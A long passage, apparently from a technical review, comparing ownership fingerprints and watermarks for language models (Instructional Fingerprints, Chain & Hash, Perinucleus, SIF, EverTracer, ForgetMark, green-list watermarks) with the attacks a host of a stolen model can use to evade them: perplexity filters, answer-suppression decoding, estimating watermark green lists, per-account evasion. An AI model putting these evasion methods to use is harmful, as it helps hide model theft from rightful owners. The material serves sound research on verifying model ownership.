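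The utility figures may understate how much the filter affects customers, though, because they come from benchmarks of well-formed questions, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to stop. Customers also paste in error logs, tables of figures, chemical formulas and half-finished code. WildChat better represents such traffic. The filter separated WildChat prompts almost perfectly from the RoFL queries, but Nasery and colleagues show the false alarms only as a curve.

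An owner could try to lower the average by surrounding the noise with ordinary text. Suppose a 32-token string has a log-perplexity of 9, or a perplexity of about 8,100, and the owner adds 200 tokens of normal prose with a log-perplexity of 4. The query then averages 4.7, a perplexity of about 109, which many genuine queries would exceed. The host can respond by measuring perplexity in short windows rather than across the whole query. The owner would also have to check that the string still produces its response inside the longer text.

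### What a filter costs the host

When tests are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make the host refuse many customer requests for each test it blocks. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 50 of which are tests, and its filter catches every test but wrongly flags 1% of customer requests. The host would refuse about 10,000 customer requests to block 50 tests, so only about one flagged request in 200 would come from the owner. For half of the flagged requests to be tests, the filter could wrongly flag only about one customer request in 20,000.

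| Genuine requests wrongly flagged | Customers refused per day | Share of flagged requests that are tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 33% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 50% |

A host may still accept 10,000 refusals a day. If every refusal counts as a wrong answer, a 1% false alarm rate lowers normalized utility by only about one percentage point, well within the losses that other attacks cause. But the refusals would repeatedly affect the same customers, such as those who paste in logs or mix languages.

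Sending flagged requests to a weaker model harms customers less than refusing to answer. If the stolen model is right 80% of the time and the substitute 60%, the 10,000 diverted customers receive about 2,000 extra wrong answers instead of 10,000 refusals. The owner also sees a plausible reply instead of an error message.

A refusal proves little, because an honest service may well run a perplexity filter, which developers have proposed as a defence against attackers who use GCG strings to get around safety rules. An owner could test for a filter by sending nonsense strings that aren't fingerprints, but if the service refused those too, the owner would know only that it has a filter, not whose model is behind it.

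### Comparing answers with a second model

A perplexity filter cannot detect a fingerprint whose text is ordinary. The owner can easily build such a fingerprint for a model that takes images as well as text by hiding the trigger in an image. In a scheme called PLA, the owner makes faint changes to a photograph, such as one of a skier, and asks the model to describe it. The protected model replies with a fixed phrase such as "CVPR conference".

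*SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) showed how a host could catch this too. In its Semantic Divergence Attack, the host runs a small public model, InternVL3-1B, alongside the stolen one. The host flags a query if its perplexity exceeds 1,000 or if the two models' answers have too little in common. It then returns the small model's answer. One measure of overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out common words such as "the". A value below 0.1 flags the query. The small model doesn't carry the owner's fingerprint, so it describes the skier.

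Zhao and colleagues also designed SIF, a fingerprint meant to survive this attack. The owner first uses watermarking software to make the protected model describe a photograph while favouring tokens from a secret list that covers half the vocabulary. The owner then adjusts the photograph, by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, until the model produces a description like this without the software. To check a suspect model, the verifier sends it the altered photograph and counts the listed tokens in the reply. An unrelated model would use about 40 listed tokens in an 80-token reply, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 if the tokens were independent. A count of 56 would therefore be strong evidence that the suspect came from the protected model.

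| Queries | Average perplexity | Range | Matches under attack, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Matches under attack, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users' | 76 | 10–805 | – | – |
| Instructional Fingerprints | 2,467 | 1,390–7,196 | 0% | 0% |
| ProFLingo | 1,261 | 1,028–1,611 | 0% | 0% |
| PLA | 47 | 28–74 | 7% | 11% |
| SIF | 45 | 31–54 | 86% | 85% |

SIF passes because its answers describe the picture sensibly and hide the secret in their choice of words. Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each exchange was a test. It flagged 86% of the PLA exchanges and 4% of the SIF exchanges.

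The attack increased computation by about 14% and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of ordinary queries. At a million queries a day, 5% would be 50,000 queries answered by a model with about a seventh as many parameters as the stolen one. These queries are probably harder than average, because the two models are most likely to disagree on hard questions that the stolen model gets right and the small one gets wrong, which are the questions a host steals a good model to answer.

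Altering every uploaded picture works better against SIF than trying to recognise the test queries. SIF's match rate fell to 18% when Zhao and colleagues compressed the pictures as JPEG files before showing them to LLaVA, and to 23% when they resized them. A host could do this to every upload without most customers noticing. With 200 queries, an 18% rate would still give the owner 36 matches, compared with none from the unrelated models tested. But that zero may partly result from the test's design, because Zhao and colleagues set each query's threshold so that no unrelated model would pass it.

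### Queries written to look natural

Owners of text-only models have to make the words look ordinary. A plain English phrase passes filters, but customers may type it by accident. In *Construction-Driven Injection*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both detection and accidental use by mixing languages. They take a sentence in one of twelve languages, such as Vietnamese or Polish, replace some of its nouns with words from other less common languages and borrow some foreign grammar. Each token still belongs to a real word, but people are unlikely to write that sentence. They then place the sentence inside an ordinary question in the main language and edit the model's weights so that the model gives a fixed response.

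The mixed sentences had an average perplexity of 96, and none exceeded 102. Ordinary instructions averaged 89, while fingerprints made of random tokens averaged 1,302. A perplexity threshold low enough to block the mixed sentences would therefore also block many customers' queries.

Cui and colleagues also tested a filter aimed more directly at their method, using two programs that identify the language of a text. The programs flagged 37% of the bare mixed-language sentences as mixed or in the wrong language. When the sentences were placed inside ordinary questions, the rate fell to 4%, close to the 3% for genuine questions in the same languages. None of the fingerprints was triggered by accident in their tests.

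Their host, however, knows only that the model may have a fingerprint, not what form it takes. A host that knew the method could generate thousands of such questions and train a detector on them, much as Hitaj and Mancini did with abstract images. The language identifiers had no such training, so this host could probably catch more than their 4%. A host whose customers nearly all write in English could more simply send every question in another language to a different model and lose very little business.

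*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the GCG search but makes the answers easier to check. The method takes multiple-choice questions and searches for a 20-token string that moves the protected model from its normal answer to one to which it had assigned very low probability. The verifier sends 20 such questions and counts how often the suspect model picks the planned answer. There are only four possible answers, so the wording of the reply doesn't matter.

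Across four protected models, the method reached an average AUC of 0.986, against 0.913 for the best of three earlier methods. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. This result is for the version that keeps the whole string in one place, so the query looks like any other GCG query. One such query has "Haskell", "Soil" and fragments of program code before a question about minerals.

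To make the queries less conspicuous, Wu and colleagues split the string into four or eight pieces, spread them through the question and introduced each with a phrase such as "note this clue:". This lowered perplexity over the whole query and in short windows, and the check still separated derived models from independent ones well. The results suggest that GCG queries can be made more natural without losing their effect, at least as measured by perplexity, contrary to what Nasery and colleagues had argued.

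A query with low perplexity can still look unnatural to a reader. The question about minerals now includes the line "use this short hint: imgumber". A language model acting as a judge might well notice that line, and a host that knows the method could search for the introductory phrases, which give the query away just as the hint in Instructional Fingerprints does. Wu and colleagues assume that the service answers the verifier's questions. They measured perplexity without running a filter, so it is unknown how many of their queries a filtering host would stop.

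A mediocre filter might be enough to defeat this check. In one set of comparisons, models derived from Mistral-7B gave the planned answer 43% of the time on average, or 8.6 times in 20, while independent models gave it 16% of the time, or 3.2 times in 20. A refusal counts as a miss, so a filter that stopped 60% of the questions would reduce the derived models' average to 3.4, almost the same as the independent models'. The host in Nasery and colleagues' work, by contrast, needed a nearly perfect filter because its model would otherwise have matched nearly every query.

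### Judging accounts instead of queries

All of these filters process one query at a time, but a host also knows which account sent each query. The experiments above don't cover a host that uses this knowledge, so the following argument relies on reasoning with assumed numbers.

A filter that is too weak to be useful on single queries can still identify the owner if the host counts flags per account. Suppose the owner's queries look so natural that the filter flags only 30% of them, and that it flags 1% of ordinary queries. If the owner sends 20 tests from one account, the host can expect six flags, while a customer who sends 20 ordinary queries will usually produce none. A rule that blocks any account with at least three flags would block the owner 96% of the time and an ordinary customer only about once in a thousand.

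The rule's one drawback for the host is that it acts late. The third flag comes, on average, with the tenth test, when the owner already has the answers to the first nine. To avoid this, the host could treat every new account as suspect and give it a weaker model until it has built up a normal history. New customers would then get the weaker model while they were deciding whether to pay.

The owner can respond by spreading the tests across accounts. If 20 accounts each send one test and 19 ordinary queries, the three-flag rule would block about one account in 200. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that an owner can mix tests with normal queries. However, a filter that acts on each query would still stop about six of the 20 tests. The owner would also have to use each test only once, because seeing the same strange question from several accounts would help the host recognise it as a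 test.

Using many accounts also lets the owner send the same ordinary questions from old and new accounts and compare the answers. If the quality differs consistently, the host may be serving them different models. But using many accounts also makes the evidence harder to present. The owner needs a payment method and perhaps an identity for each account, and may break the service's terms by opening so many. If the host does serve different models to different accounts, a match shows only what one account received on one day, so the owner needs records showing which account received each answer.

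## Suppressing memorised answers

A verification query that reads like ordinary English gets past the filters, and the model then produces the owner's secret answer. The host can still keep that answer from the owner, because its software picks every token of the reply. The host can do this without knowing which queries are tests, as long as its method of picking tokens rarely outputs a memorised answer and still gives customers good replies. Nasery and Oh (2025), in *Towards Secure Model Sharing with Approximate Fingerprints*, proposed attacks of this kind, and Nasery and colleagues then tried three of them on six schemes that plant fixed answers in a model.

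### Six ways to plant an answer

Instructional Fingerprinting, the oldest of the six, uses queries that no customer would type. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) combine classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens with the word "FINGERPRINT", and train the model to answer ten such queries with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Chain & Hash can use natural but unusual questions. To guard against false claims, it uses a cryptographic hash of the whole question set to pick each answer from a list of 256 words and short phrases, such as "Sure".

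A model has to change a good deal to learn a hashed answer, because the answer has nothing to do with its question. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase et al., 2025) introduced Perinucleus sampling, which changes the model less. The owner takes an ordinary English query, ranks the possible next tokens by probability, skips the top ones until they add up to 80%, and picks at random from the next three. The resulting answer is unusual but still makes sense. In *ImF* (Wu, Xue et al., 2025), software first writes the answer, a natural sentence whose word choices encode the owner's identity, and a language model then writes a question to fit it.

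The last two schemes edit a small set of weights directly. *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) links short phrases that the model only weakly associates, such as "MODEL OWNER" and "MICROSOFT". *EditMF* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) plants an invented fact. A hash of the owner's identity selects an author, a novel and a protagonist from three lists of 256 entries each, and the edited model names that protagonist when asked about the novel.

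### From exact prefix to keyword

How easily a host can hide these answers depends on how the owner checks replies for them. Nasery and colleagues illustrate the matching rules with the question "What is the capital of France?", although a real fingerprint would need an answer that other models don't give. For two possible planted answers, the table shows whether each reply starts with the whole answer (prefix), contains it anywhere (substring) or contains the keyword "Paris" (keyword).

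| Reply | Planted answer: "Paris" | Planted answer: "The capital of France is Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Prefix, substring, keyword | Keyword |
| "Paris is the capital of France" | Prefix, substring, keyword | Keyword |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | Substring, keyword | Prefix, substring, keyword |
| "I am not sure" | None | None |

An even stricter form of the prefix rule compares tokens instead of text. It would reject "Paris" if the model had spelled the word with the two tokens "Par" and "is".

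Looser rules work better for some planted answers than others. The planted answer in one Perinucleus fingerprint was the token "Pl". The model normally began its reply with "Plum blossoms", and under a weak attack it began with "Answer: Plunge into the sea", which still satisfied the substring rule. But if the rule ignores capitals, as it does in the Paris example, it would also accept any reply containing "place", "people" or "explain". An invented name such as EditMF's "Valen Aurelius" is far less likely to appear by chance.

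Perinucleus answers carry a further risk because other models may also find them plausible. The owner picks from three candidates, so the only guaranteed limit on an accidental match is one in three per query. In tests, most unrelated models gave the planted answer a probability well below 10%. An owner who relied on the guarantee alone would use the bound

P(at least m accidental matches) ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²),

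where M is the number of queries. With 128 queries, keeping false accusations below 5 in 100,000 would require 68 matches. The host could then escape by spoiling 61 answers, less than half of them.

### Three attacks on "Paris"

The simplest attack, SuppressTop-k, discards the k most probable tokens at each of the first n steps and samples from the rest. Suppose the most probable first tokens are "Paris", "paris", "The" and "Par", in that order. With k = 2, the reply will probably start with "The", as in "The capital of France is Paris". This defeats the prefix rule but not the substring or keyword rule. Discarding more tokens can make the attack less effective. With k = 3, the reply may start with "Par", which the model completes to "Paris", so even the prefix rule matches.

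SuppressTop-k spoiled every Instructional Fingerprints answer when the owner compared tokens, about 80% when the owner compared the beginning of the text, and only 38% under the keyword rule. Training had raised the probability of several spellings of the answer, and the model often returned to the answer later in its reply.

SuppressNeighbor deals with both problems. The host makes a list of the most probable first tokens and blocks them for several steps, along with any token that is the beginning of a listed word or begins with one. If "Paris" is on the list, the host also blocks "paris" and "Par", so the model can't finish "The capital of France is" with the planted word. After those steps the host samples normally, so a long reply can recover.

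This attack fails when the secret word is not a likely first token. An owner could plant the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and look only for "Paris". The host would then block "The" and similar openings, but the model might still write "Capital of France is Paris".

SuppressLookahead finds the secret word by drafting several replies, each from a different likely first token. The host records the most probable tokens at every position, drops common words and words from the question, then looks for tokens that keep appearing with high probability. "Paris" would turn up in almost every draft, so the host lowers its probability in the real reply. In the same test on Instructional Fingerprints, this left only two in 16 answers (12.5%) detectable by keyword.

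The drafts take extra computing. Five drafts of 16 tokens, for example, would mean generating 80 extra tokens for every reply. Applying the attack to every query would also suppress some correct answers to customers' factual questions, because those answers keep appearing in the drafts too.

A host can also try to suppress planted answers with instructions alone. Wu and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction that the host places before each query) that tells the model to look for signs of a fingerprint and then reason towards an answer that fits the question. In a later test on six Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models, Wu and colleagues found that this prompt reduced the average match rate of Instructional Fingerprints from 83% to 0% and that of Chain & Hash from 37% to 13%. The rate for ImF fell only from 85% to 72%, and that for EditMF from 100% to 93%.

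ImF and EditMF probably did better because their planted answers already fit their questions. The comparison favours them, though, since overlapping teams designed both schemes and the attack. The Chain & Hash figure was also poor before the attack, so it is weak evidence of how a well-planted version of that scheme would perform. Attacks on token probabilities don't depend on whether an answer makes sense, and they were much more effective against ImF.

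### Why high confidence gives an answer away

A host could instead raise the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random. The software divides every token's score by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens and the planted one has a probability of 99% at T = 1, or odds of 99 to 1. At T = 2 the odds fall to the square root of 99, about 10 to 1, which still gives the planted token a probability of 91%. In the Perinucleus experiments, higher temperatures damaged benchmark scores faster than they hid fingerprints.

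Memorised answers survive random sampling because the model gives them a high probability, but this also makes them easy to detect. Chain & Hash training, for example, continues until every planted answer has a probability of at least 0.9. The host can therefore suppress the top token only when its probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9, which leaves most tokens unchanged. With SuppressNeighbor, the host can use one threshold for adding a token to the blocked list and a higher one for blocking it later (0.5 and 0.9 in one of Nasery and colleagues' examples).

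In an example from the same researchers, a Chain & Hash query about the thorny branches of a bougainvillea has the planted answer "Every". When SuppressTop-k removed the top token at each of the first eight steps, the reply contained the invented word "B-brachysomes". When it acted over four steps and only above the 0.9 threshold, the model explained that the thorns defend the plant against herbivores. The threshold helped, but the shorter attack probably contributed to the improvement too.

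A model can also be highly confident in an answer that was not planted. A good model is nearly certain that the capital of France is Paris, so the same threshold would suppress the correct answer for a customer who asked. Confidence is also high in the middle of a word, where one token often determines the next. The detector is still useful because the model is less certain about the first few tokens of most replies.

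An owner could try to stay below the threshold by planting two answers to one query, which Nasery, Hayase and colleagues suggested to make fingerprints easier to detect at high temperatures. If each answer had a probability of about 50%, a threshold of 0.9 on the top token would miss both. The host could then add up the probabilities of the top two tokens and suppress both, but this would interfere with many more ordinary replies. No experiment has tested either method.

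### Can an owner plant a less confident answer?

Nasery and colleagues argue that lowering confidence creates a new problem because the model forgets weakly memorised answers when someone fine-tunes it on unrelated data. Their evidence comes mainly from the Perinucleus experiments, in which they planted 1,024 answers in Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned it on Alpaca (a general set of instructions and replies), and counted how many answers survived. Some runs used regularisation, which mixed in ordinary text and repeatedly pulled the weights back towards the original model.

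| Planted answers | Regularisation | Benchmark score | Answers surviving fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random tokens | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Regularisation kept the model more useful but made it forget more. In the fingerprinted models, the answers that later disappeared tended to have lower probabilities from the start. Both results support the dilemma.

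The table also shows that confidence is only part of the explanation. Training normally stopped once the loss fell below 0.005, which corresponds to an average probability of about 99.5% for the planted answer. Without regularisation, most runs reached that point quickly, yet 97% of the Perinucleus answers survived, compared with only 40% of the random ones. Answers that were already plausible under the model were much harder to erase. The owner can also simulate fine-tuning while planting the answers, which raised the survival rate from 97.1% to 99.3%. The same technique might preserve less confident answers, but no one has tested this yet.

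FPEdit seems to avoid the dilemma. Nasery and colleagues found that models produced its planted answers with less confidence than those of the other schemes, which made detection harder. Wang and colleagues found that 98% of its answers survived when they retrained all the weights of four models on three datasets. Nearly all survived when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

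But the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments must have been quite confident. Each of the four models gave ten sampled replies to each of ten queries, and every reply matched before fine-tuning. If each reply had a 95% chance of matching, a model would produce 100 matches only 0.6% of the time. The sampling settings also discarded the least likely tokens, so a token with a probability of 95% would always be chosen. The planted tokens therefore probably had probabilities close to 95% or above, which a threshold of 0.9 would catch. Nasery and colleagues measured confidence in different models, so FPEdit weakens the dilemma but doesn't refute it.

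High confidence does not guarantee that an answer survives, either. Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, took four models with Chain & Hash fingerprints and fine-tuned each on three datasets. The match rate fell from 90–100% to zero in all twelve cases, whereas Russinovich and colleagues had found that these fingerprints survived most fine-tuning. Results for Instructional Fingerprinting also conflict. Xu, Han and Xing found that none of its answers survived in Llama 3 8B, while Wang and colleagues found that all survived in the instruction-tuned version. Survival seems to depend heavily on the model and on exactly how the researchers planted the answers.

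### Results by scheme and matching rule

Nasery and colleagues planted 16 or 128 fingerprints in each of their Llama and Qwen models, which had about 1 or 8 billion parameters. They measured utility on the four benchmarks described earlier. The owner normally received one reply of at most 24 tokens per query, and the attacks altered fewer than 16 of those tokens. The table shows the share of answers that the best reported attacks spoiled.

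| Scheme | Fingerprints | Prefix rule | Looser rule | Utility lost under the looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 16 | 100% | 100% (keyword) | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | 128 | 100% | 95% (substring) | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | 16 | 100% | 100% (substring) | Under 5% |
| ImF | 16 | – | 100% (substring) | About 5% |
| FPEdit | 16 | High | About 90% (substring) | About 10% |
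| EditMF, one query per fact | 16 | – | 100% (keyword) | Very little |
| EditMF, four paraphrases per fact | 16 | – | About 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama (keyword) | Very little |

The paper's summary table lists an attack success rate of 100% against both Chain & Hash and FPEdit. This is fair to the schemes as designed, since both use the prefix rule. But if the owner looks further into the reply, the rates fall to 95% for Chain & Hash and about 90% for FPEdit. With 16 fingerprints, a 90% success rate would leave the owner with one or two matches. Attacking FPEdit also reduces the model's utility about twice as much as attacking most other schemes.

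The summary table's figure of 94% for EditMF is close to the Qwen result, but the rate on Llama was much lower. On Llama, the owner asked about each of the 16 invented facts in four different ways and counted a match if any reply named the right protagonist. About five facts still matched. A hash picks each protagonist from 256 names, so an unrelated model that names one character per reply has at most a 4/256 chance of matching a given fact in four tries. At that rate, the chance of five or more accidental matches is about 3.5 in a million, so the owner would have a strong case on Llama. The single remaining match on Qwen would be weak evidence, since an unrelated model would get at least one match up to 22% of the time.

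If the host learned the names of all 256 protagonists, perhaps from an earlier dispute, it could block them all, and customers would hardly notice because the characters don't exist. Owners can avoid this by making a new list of names for each model and keeping it secret until they claim ownership.

Instructional Fingerprinting was weak partly because of its own safeguards. To stop the model from giving the secret answer to similar queries, the training data included random messages with the reply "I am sorry, this is a random message". Suppressing just the first token often made the model give that apology. By contrast, Chain & Hash surrounds its training questions with random tokens, which made the model more likely to give the planted answer later in an attacked reply.

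ImF's planted answers are whole sentences, so the owner can also accept replies that nearly match. Nasery and colleagues tried this with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They required a score above 0.9, and SuppressTop-k still made every answer fail, with a utility loss below 10%. One attacked reply kept "fossil fuels, bleaching, and anonymity" from the planted sentence but changed the opening, and scored about 0.67. The owner can't simply lower the threshold to 0.6, because the owner's prompt requested a summary mentioning those subjects, and an unrelated model would use many of the same words.

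The short replies may have helped the host. An owner could ask for several paragraphs and look for the planted answer after the attack stops. The host could run the attack for longer, but that would put more of its customers' text at risk. How this trade-off works out in long replies is an open question.

Nasery and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, or models that use tools. An attack confined to the first few tokens of a reasoning model's output might miss a planted answer that comes thousands of tokens later. The host could start the attack where the final answer begins, but the planted word might already have appeared in the reasoning. When a model uses a tool, it writes a command in a rigid format, so it correctly gives many tokens a probability close to 1, and suppressing one of them could break the command.

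### Fingerprints without a fixed answer

An owner can accept replies that are roughly right instead of requiring exact answers. Nasery and Oh propose training and checking fingerprints this way, and the iSeal scheme also tolerates errors in the reply. EverTracer and ForgetMark instead test for traces of training that no single answer reveals.

For EverTracer, the owner fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary texts, such as news articles, and later checks whether a suspect model has memorised them. A memorised text should be noticeably more probable than slightly altered versions of itself. The owner replaces about 30% of the words to make several versions of each text, and compares the suspect with a reference model trained on other texts from the same source. With the sign chosen so that a higher value means stronger memorisation, the calculation is

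D(x) = log P(x) − average log P(altered versions of x), and score(x) = D_suspect(x) − D_reference(x).

The reference model corrects for texts that are easy to predict anyway. The owner sets the threshold so that it flags at most 5% of unseen texts from the same source, then counts how many of the 100 fingerprint texts exceed it. Xu and colleagues flagged 97% to 100% of the fingerprint texts in unaltered copies. After further fine-tuning, they flagged 15% to 98%, depending on the model, the texts and the new training data. Even 15 flagged texts would be useful evidence, because if each of 100 independent texts had a 5% chance of being flagged, 15 or more would be flagged in only about one in 7,000 checks.

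Suppressing tokens in the reply has no effect on EverTracer, because the owner doesn't need a reply. But the check requires the host to reveal the log-probability of every token in texts that the owner supplies, and probabilities for the tokens the model generates are not enough. A dishonest host can refuse to provide the log-probabilities of the owner's texts, or calculate them with a public model while it answers customers with the stolen one. EverTracer is therefore most useful where the host can't choose what it reveals, such as in an inspection under a court order.

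In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) marked a model by removing knowledge instead of adding it. They had GPT-4 write 500 candidate questions and kept the 100 that the model answered most confidently. They then trained the model to make its original answers to these questions extremely unlikely, using ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities. The owner asks these questions and counts a match when the original answer is missing.

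The owner can check this in two ways. In the first, the host reveals the probability of the original answer, and anything below 0.001 counts as a match. The owner may not need a full list of probabilities. Suppose the service shows its 20 most probable first tokens. If the answer's first token isn't among them and the least probable of them is below 0.001, the probability of the whole answer must also be below 0.001. The second check uses only the text of the reply. It counts a match when the reply's ROUGE-L score against the original answer is below 0.001, which in practice means that they share no words.

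Removing likely tokens from the reply won't bring back a forgotten answer, so the three suppression attacks should have little effect on the text check. The Semantic Divergence Attack, which substitutes a small public model's answer when the two models disagree, could still work. ForgetMark uses questions that were easy for the original model, so other models may also answer them correctly. Llama 3 8B assigned an average probability of 38% to the answers chosen for a Qwen model.

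The text check also risks accusing an innocent host. A service that refuses to answer, replies in another language or runs a weak model would also produce matches. Xu, Zhang and colleagues report almost no false matches on the unrelated models they used to set the thresholds, but those models were presumably set up to answer the questions. An owner could add equally easy questions that the model was not trained to forget. A derived model should answer the added questions and fail on the original ones, while a weak or uncooperative service would fail on both.

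Ordinary fine-tuning gradually restores the forgotten answers. On Mistral-7B, the text check matched all the questions at first, 82% after 1,000 training steps, 55% after 5,000 and 18% after 20,000. The check using probabilities matched 23% after 20,000 steps. Whether 18 matches out of 100 would still prove anything depends on how often unrelated models match. If they match on 5% of questions, 18 or more matches would occur by chance about twice in a million checks, but at 10% this would happen about once in a hundred.

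## Finding and removing a statistical signal

EverTracer and ForgetMark still depend on a list of particular texts or questions. An owner can avoid this by spreading the fingerprint thinly over everything the model writes about some subject. The host then has to work out the pattern or change the text enough to erase it, because blocking a few words won't hide the fingerprint.

### The green-list watermark

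The best-known pattern of this kind is the output watermark Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before each token, the generating software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, so the split after "and" differs from the split after "the". The software adds a fixed bonus δ to the score of every green token and then picks a token as usual.

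A bonus of δ = 4 multiplies the odds of picking a green token over a red one by e⁴, or about 55. If two tokens are equally likely before the bonus and only one is green, the software picks the green one 98% of the time. If the model is almost certain of the next token, the bonus rarely changes the choice.

Anyone with the key can count the green tokens, G, in a text of L tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, unmarked text should contain about γL green tokens. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that:

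z = (G − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L).

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and each answer has 200 tokens. The table compares an untouched answer with answers in which the host has suppressed most of the signal.

| Text | Green tokens | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untouched answer | 150 of 200 | 7.1 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| One answer under attack | 112 of 200 | 1.7 | 4.5% |
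| Ten such answers pooled | 1,120 of 2,000 | 5.4 | 4 in 100 million |

Ten attacked answers together give strong evidence of a watermark, even though one alone gives little. Pooling n similar answers multiplies the surplus of green tokens by n but the random variation by only √n, so z grows in proportion to √n.

### Training the watermark into one subject

A dishonest host would leave out software that adds a watermark. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the watermark into the model's weights, but only for one domain, such as French text. For each position in a French text, they calculated the original model's probabilities with the green bonus added, then trained the model to reproduce them. On other text, they trained it to keep the original probabilities. The finished model favours green tokens in French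 even when the host runs it with ordinary software.

To check a service, the owner sends 1,000 ordinary questions in French, joins the answers and calculates one z-score. The owner counts each distinct pair of neighbouring tokens only once, because a common pair that happened to be green, such as the French for "of the", could otherwise appear hundreds of times and raise the score of an unrelated model.

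This check succeeded in every test on three models, including after fine-tuning, quantization and translation of the answers into Chinese and back. A paraphrasing model trained to remove this kind of watermark greatly weakened the signal, but the check could still detect it by pooling about 50 answers. Telling the model to reply only in English did not remove the signal either, because the questions were still in French.

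With pooling, a host must keep the green share close to half. The table shows how close it must be to keep z below 4, a threshold that an unmarked model would exceed about three times in 100,000.

| Pooled answers of 200 tokens | Highest green share that keeps z below 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.1% |
| 10 | 54.5% |
| 100 | 51.4% |
| 1,000 | 50.4% |

The host doesn't have the key, so it can't measure the green share. It could suppress suspected green tokens more strongly to be safe, but a share well below half would be just as unusual for an unrelated model as one well above half. An owner who tests for deviations in both directions would notice it.

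### How the host learns the green lists

The green lists depend on the key and the previous token but not on the subject. If training lets a little of the watermark leak into other subjects, the host can learn the lists from any text the model writes, without knowing which subject the owner chose.

Nasery and colleagues found such a leak. They had a fingerprinted model continue from single common English words and tested each text for the watermark. About 35% of the texts had a p-value below 0.01, compared with the 1% one would expect from an unmarked model. (The p-value is the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high.)

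They then estimated the green lists as follows:

1. The host takes a pair of tokens, such as "and" followed by "then", and finds the probability of the second token in many contexts that end with the first.
2. It calculates the same probabilities with another model that uses the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Without a shared tokenizer, the probabilities would refer to different units.
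3. For each context S it calculates log(P_marked(then | S, and) / P_other(then | S, and)). A positive value means that the fingerprinted model favours "then" more than the other model does.
4. It combines the values across contexts, using both the largest one and the average divided by its standard error. If both are high, "then" is probably on the green list for "and".
5. While serving customers, the software lowers the scores of suspected green tokens and raises those of the others.

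The second model can be weaker than the stolen one and need not be its unmarked original. Nasery and colleagues used base models from the Llama 3.2 family and estimated lists for the 6,000 most common English words. These lists cover much of ordinary English because a single previous token determines each one. If two previous tokens determined each list, the same words would produce 36 million lists, but each word a paraphraser changed would then spoil more of the signal.

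Gloaguen and colleagues, by contrast, put the watermark into a model's answers to mathematics questions and found no leak in 1,000 answers on each of programming, health and general topics. The difference may come from the domain and the prompts. Nasery and colleagues used healthcare as the marked subject, which overlaps with much everyday text. A continuation that starts from one word can also drift into the marked subject. An owner would need to test for leaks with open-ended text as well as questions.

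### Attack success against pooled answers

Nasery and colleagues tried the attack on Llama-3.2-1B with a healthcare watermark, using 100 health questions and 200-token answers. The median p-value rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to about 0.05. They counted the attack as successful on an answer if the p-value was at least 0.01. It succeeded on 65% of answers, at 92% normalized utility. This was the lowest success rate among the ten schemes they attacked, and the host lost more utility than against most schemes with memorised answers.

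Evading detection on 65% of answers is not nearly enough for a host to defeat a pooled check. The other 35 answers still had p-values below 0.01, when an unrelated model would produce about one such answer in 100. If the answers were independent, the chance of an unrelated model producing 35 or more would be less than one in 10⁴². The median p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of about 1.6, so ten typical answers would give a pooled score of about 5.2.

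Repeated token pairs make the real evidence weaker than these figures suggest. Counting each pair once may still help the owner, because the host is most likely to have learned the most common pairs. Nasery and colleagues note that an owner could strengthen the result with more queries, and they consider this scheme more secure than those based on memorised answers.

More queries also give the host more chances to notice the domain and then block queries in it or send them to another model. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but expect blocking to be expensive. It would be expensive for a medical service that had to refuse health questions, but not for a host that refused questions in French and had almost no French-speaking customers.

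### The damage that gives the domain away

The watermark may also reveal its domain by making the model noticeably worse there. Gloaguen and colleagues chose δ = 4 partly because scores on a French benchmark hardly fell. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the benchmark did not capture most of the damage. Benchmark accuracy fell from 64% to 61%, but on 500 creative writing tasks in French, perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27 and an AI judge's average score fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10. The figures that Gloaguen and colleagues had reported as perplexity were in fact average token entropy.

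A host could look for this damage by comparing the model with its competitors in many languages and subjects. Neither team tested such a search, but a sixfold increase in perplexity should be easy to find.

The bonus does damage because it also makes implausible words more likely. If a green token had a 1% probability and all the others were red, δ = 4 would raise it to 36%. A smaller bonus does less harm, but perplexity still more than doubled at δ = 2, and at δ = 1 the signal no longer reliably survived changes such as quantization and fine-tuning.

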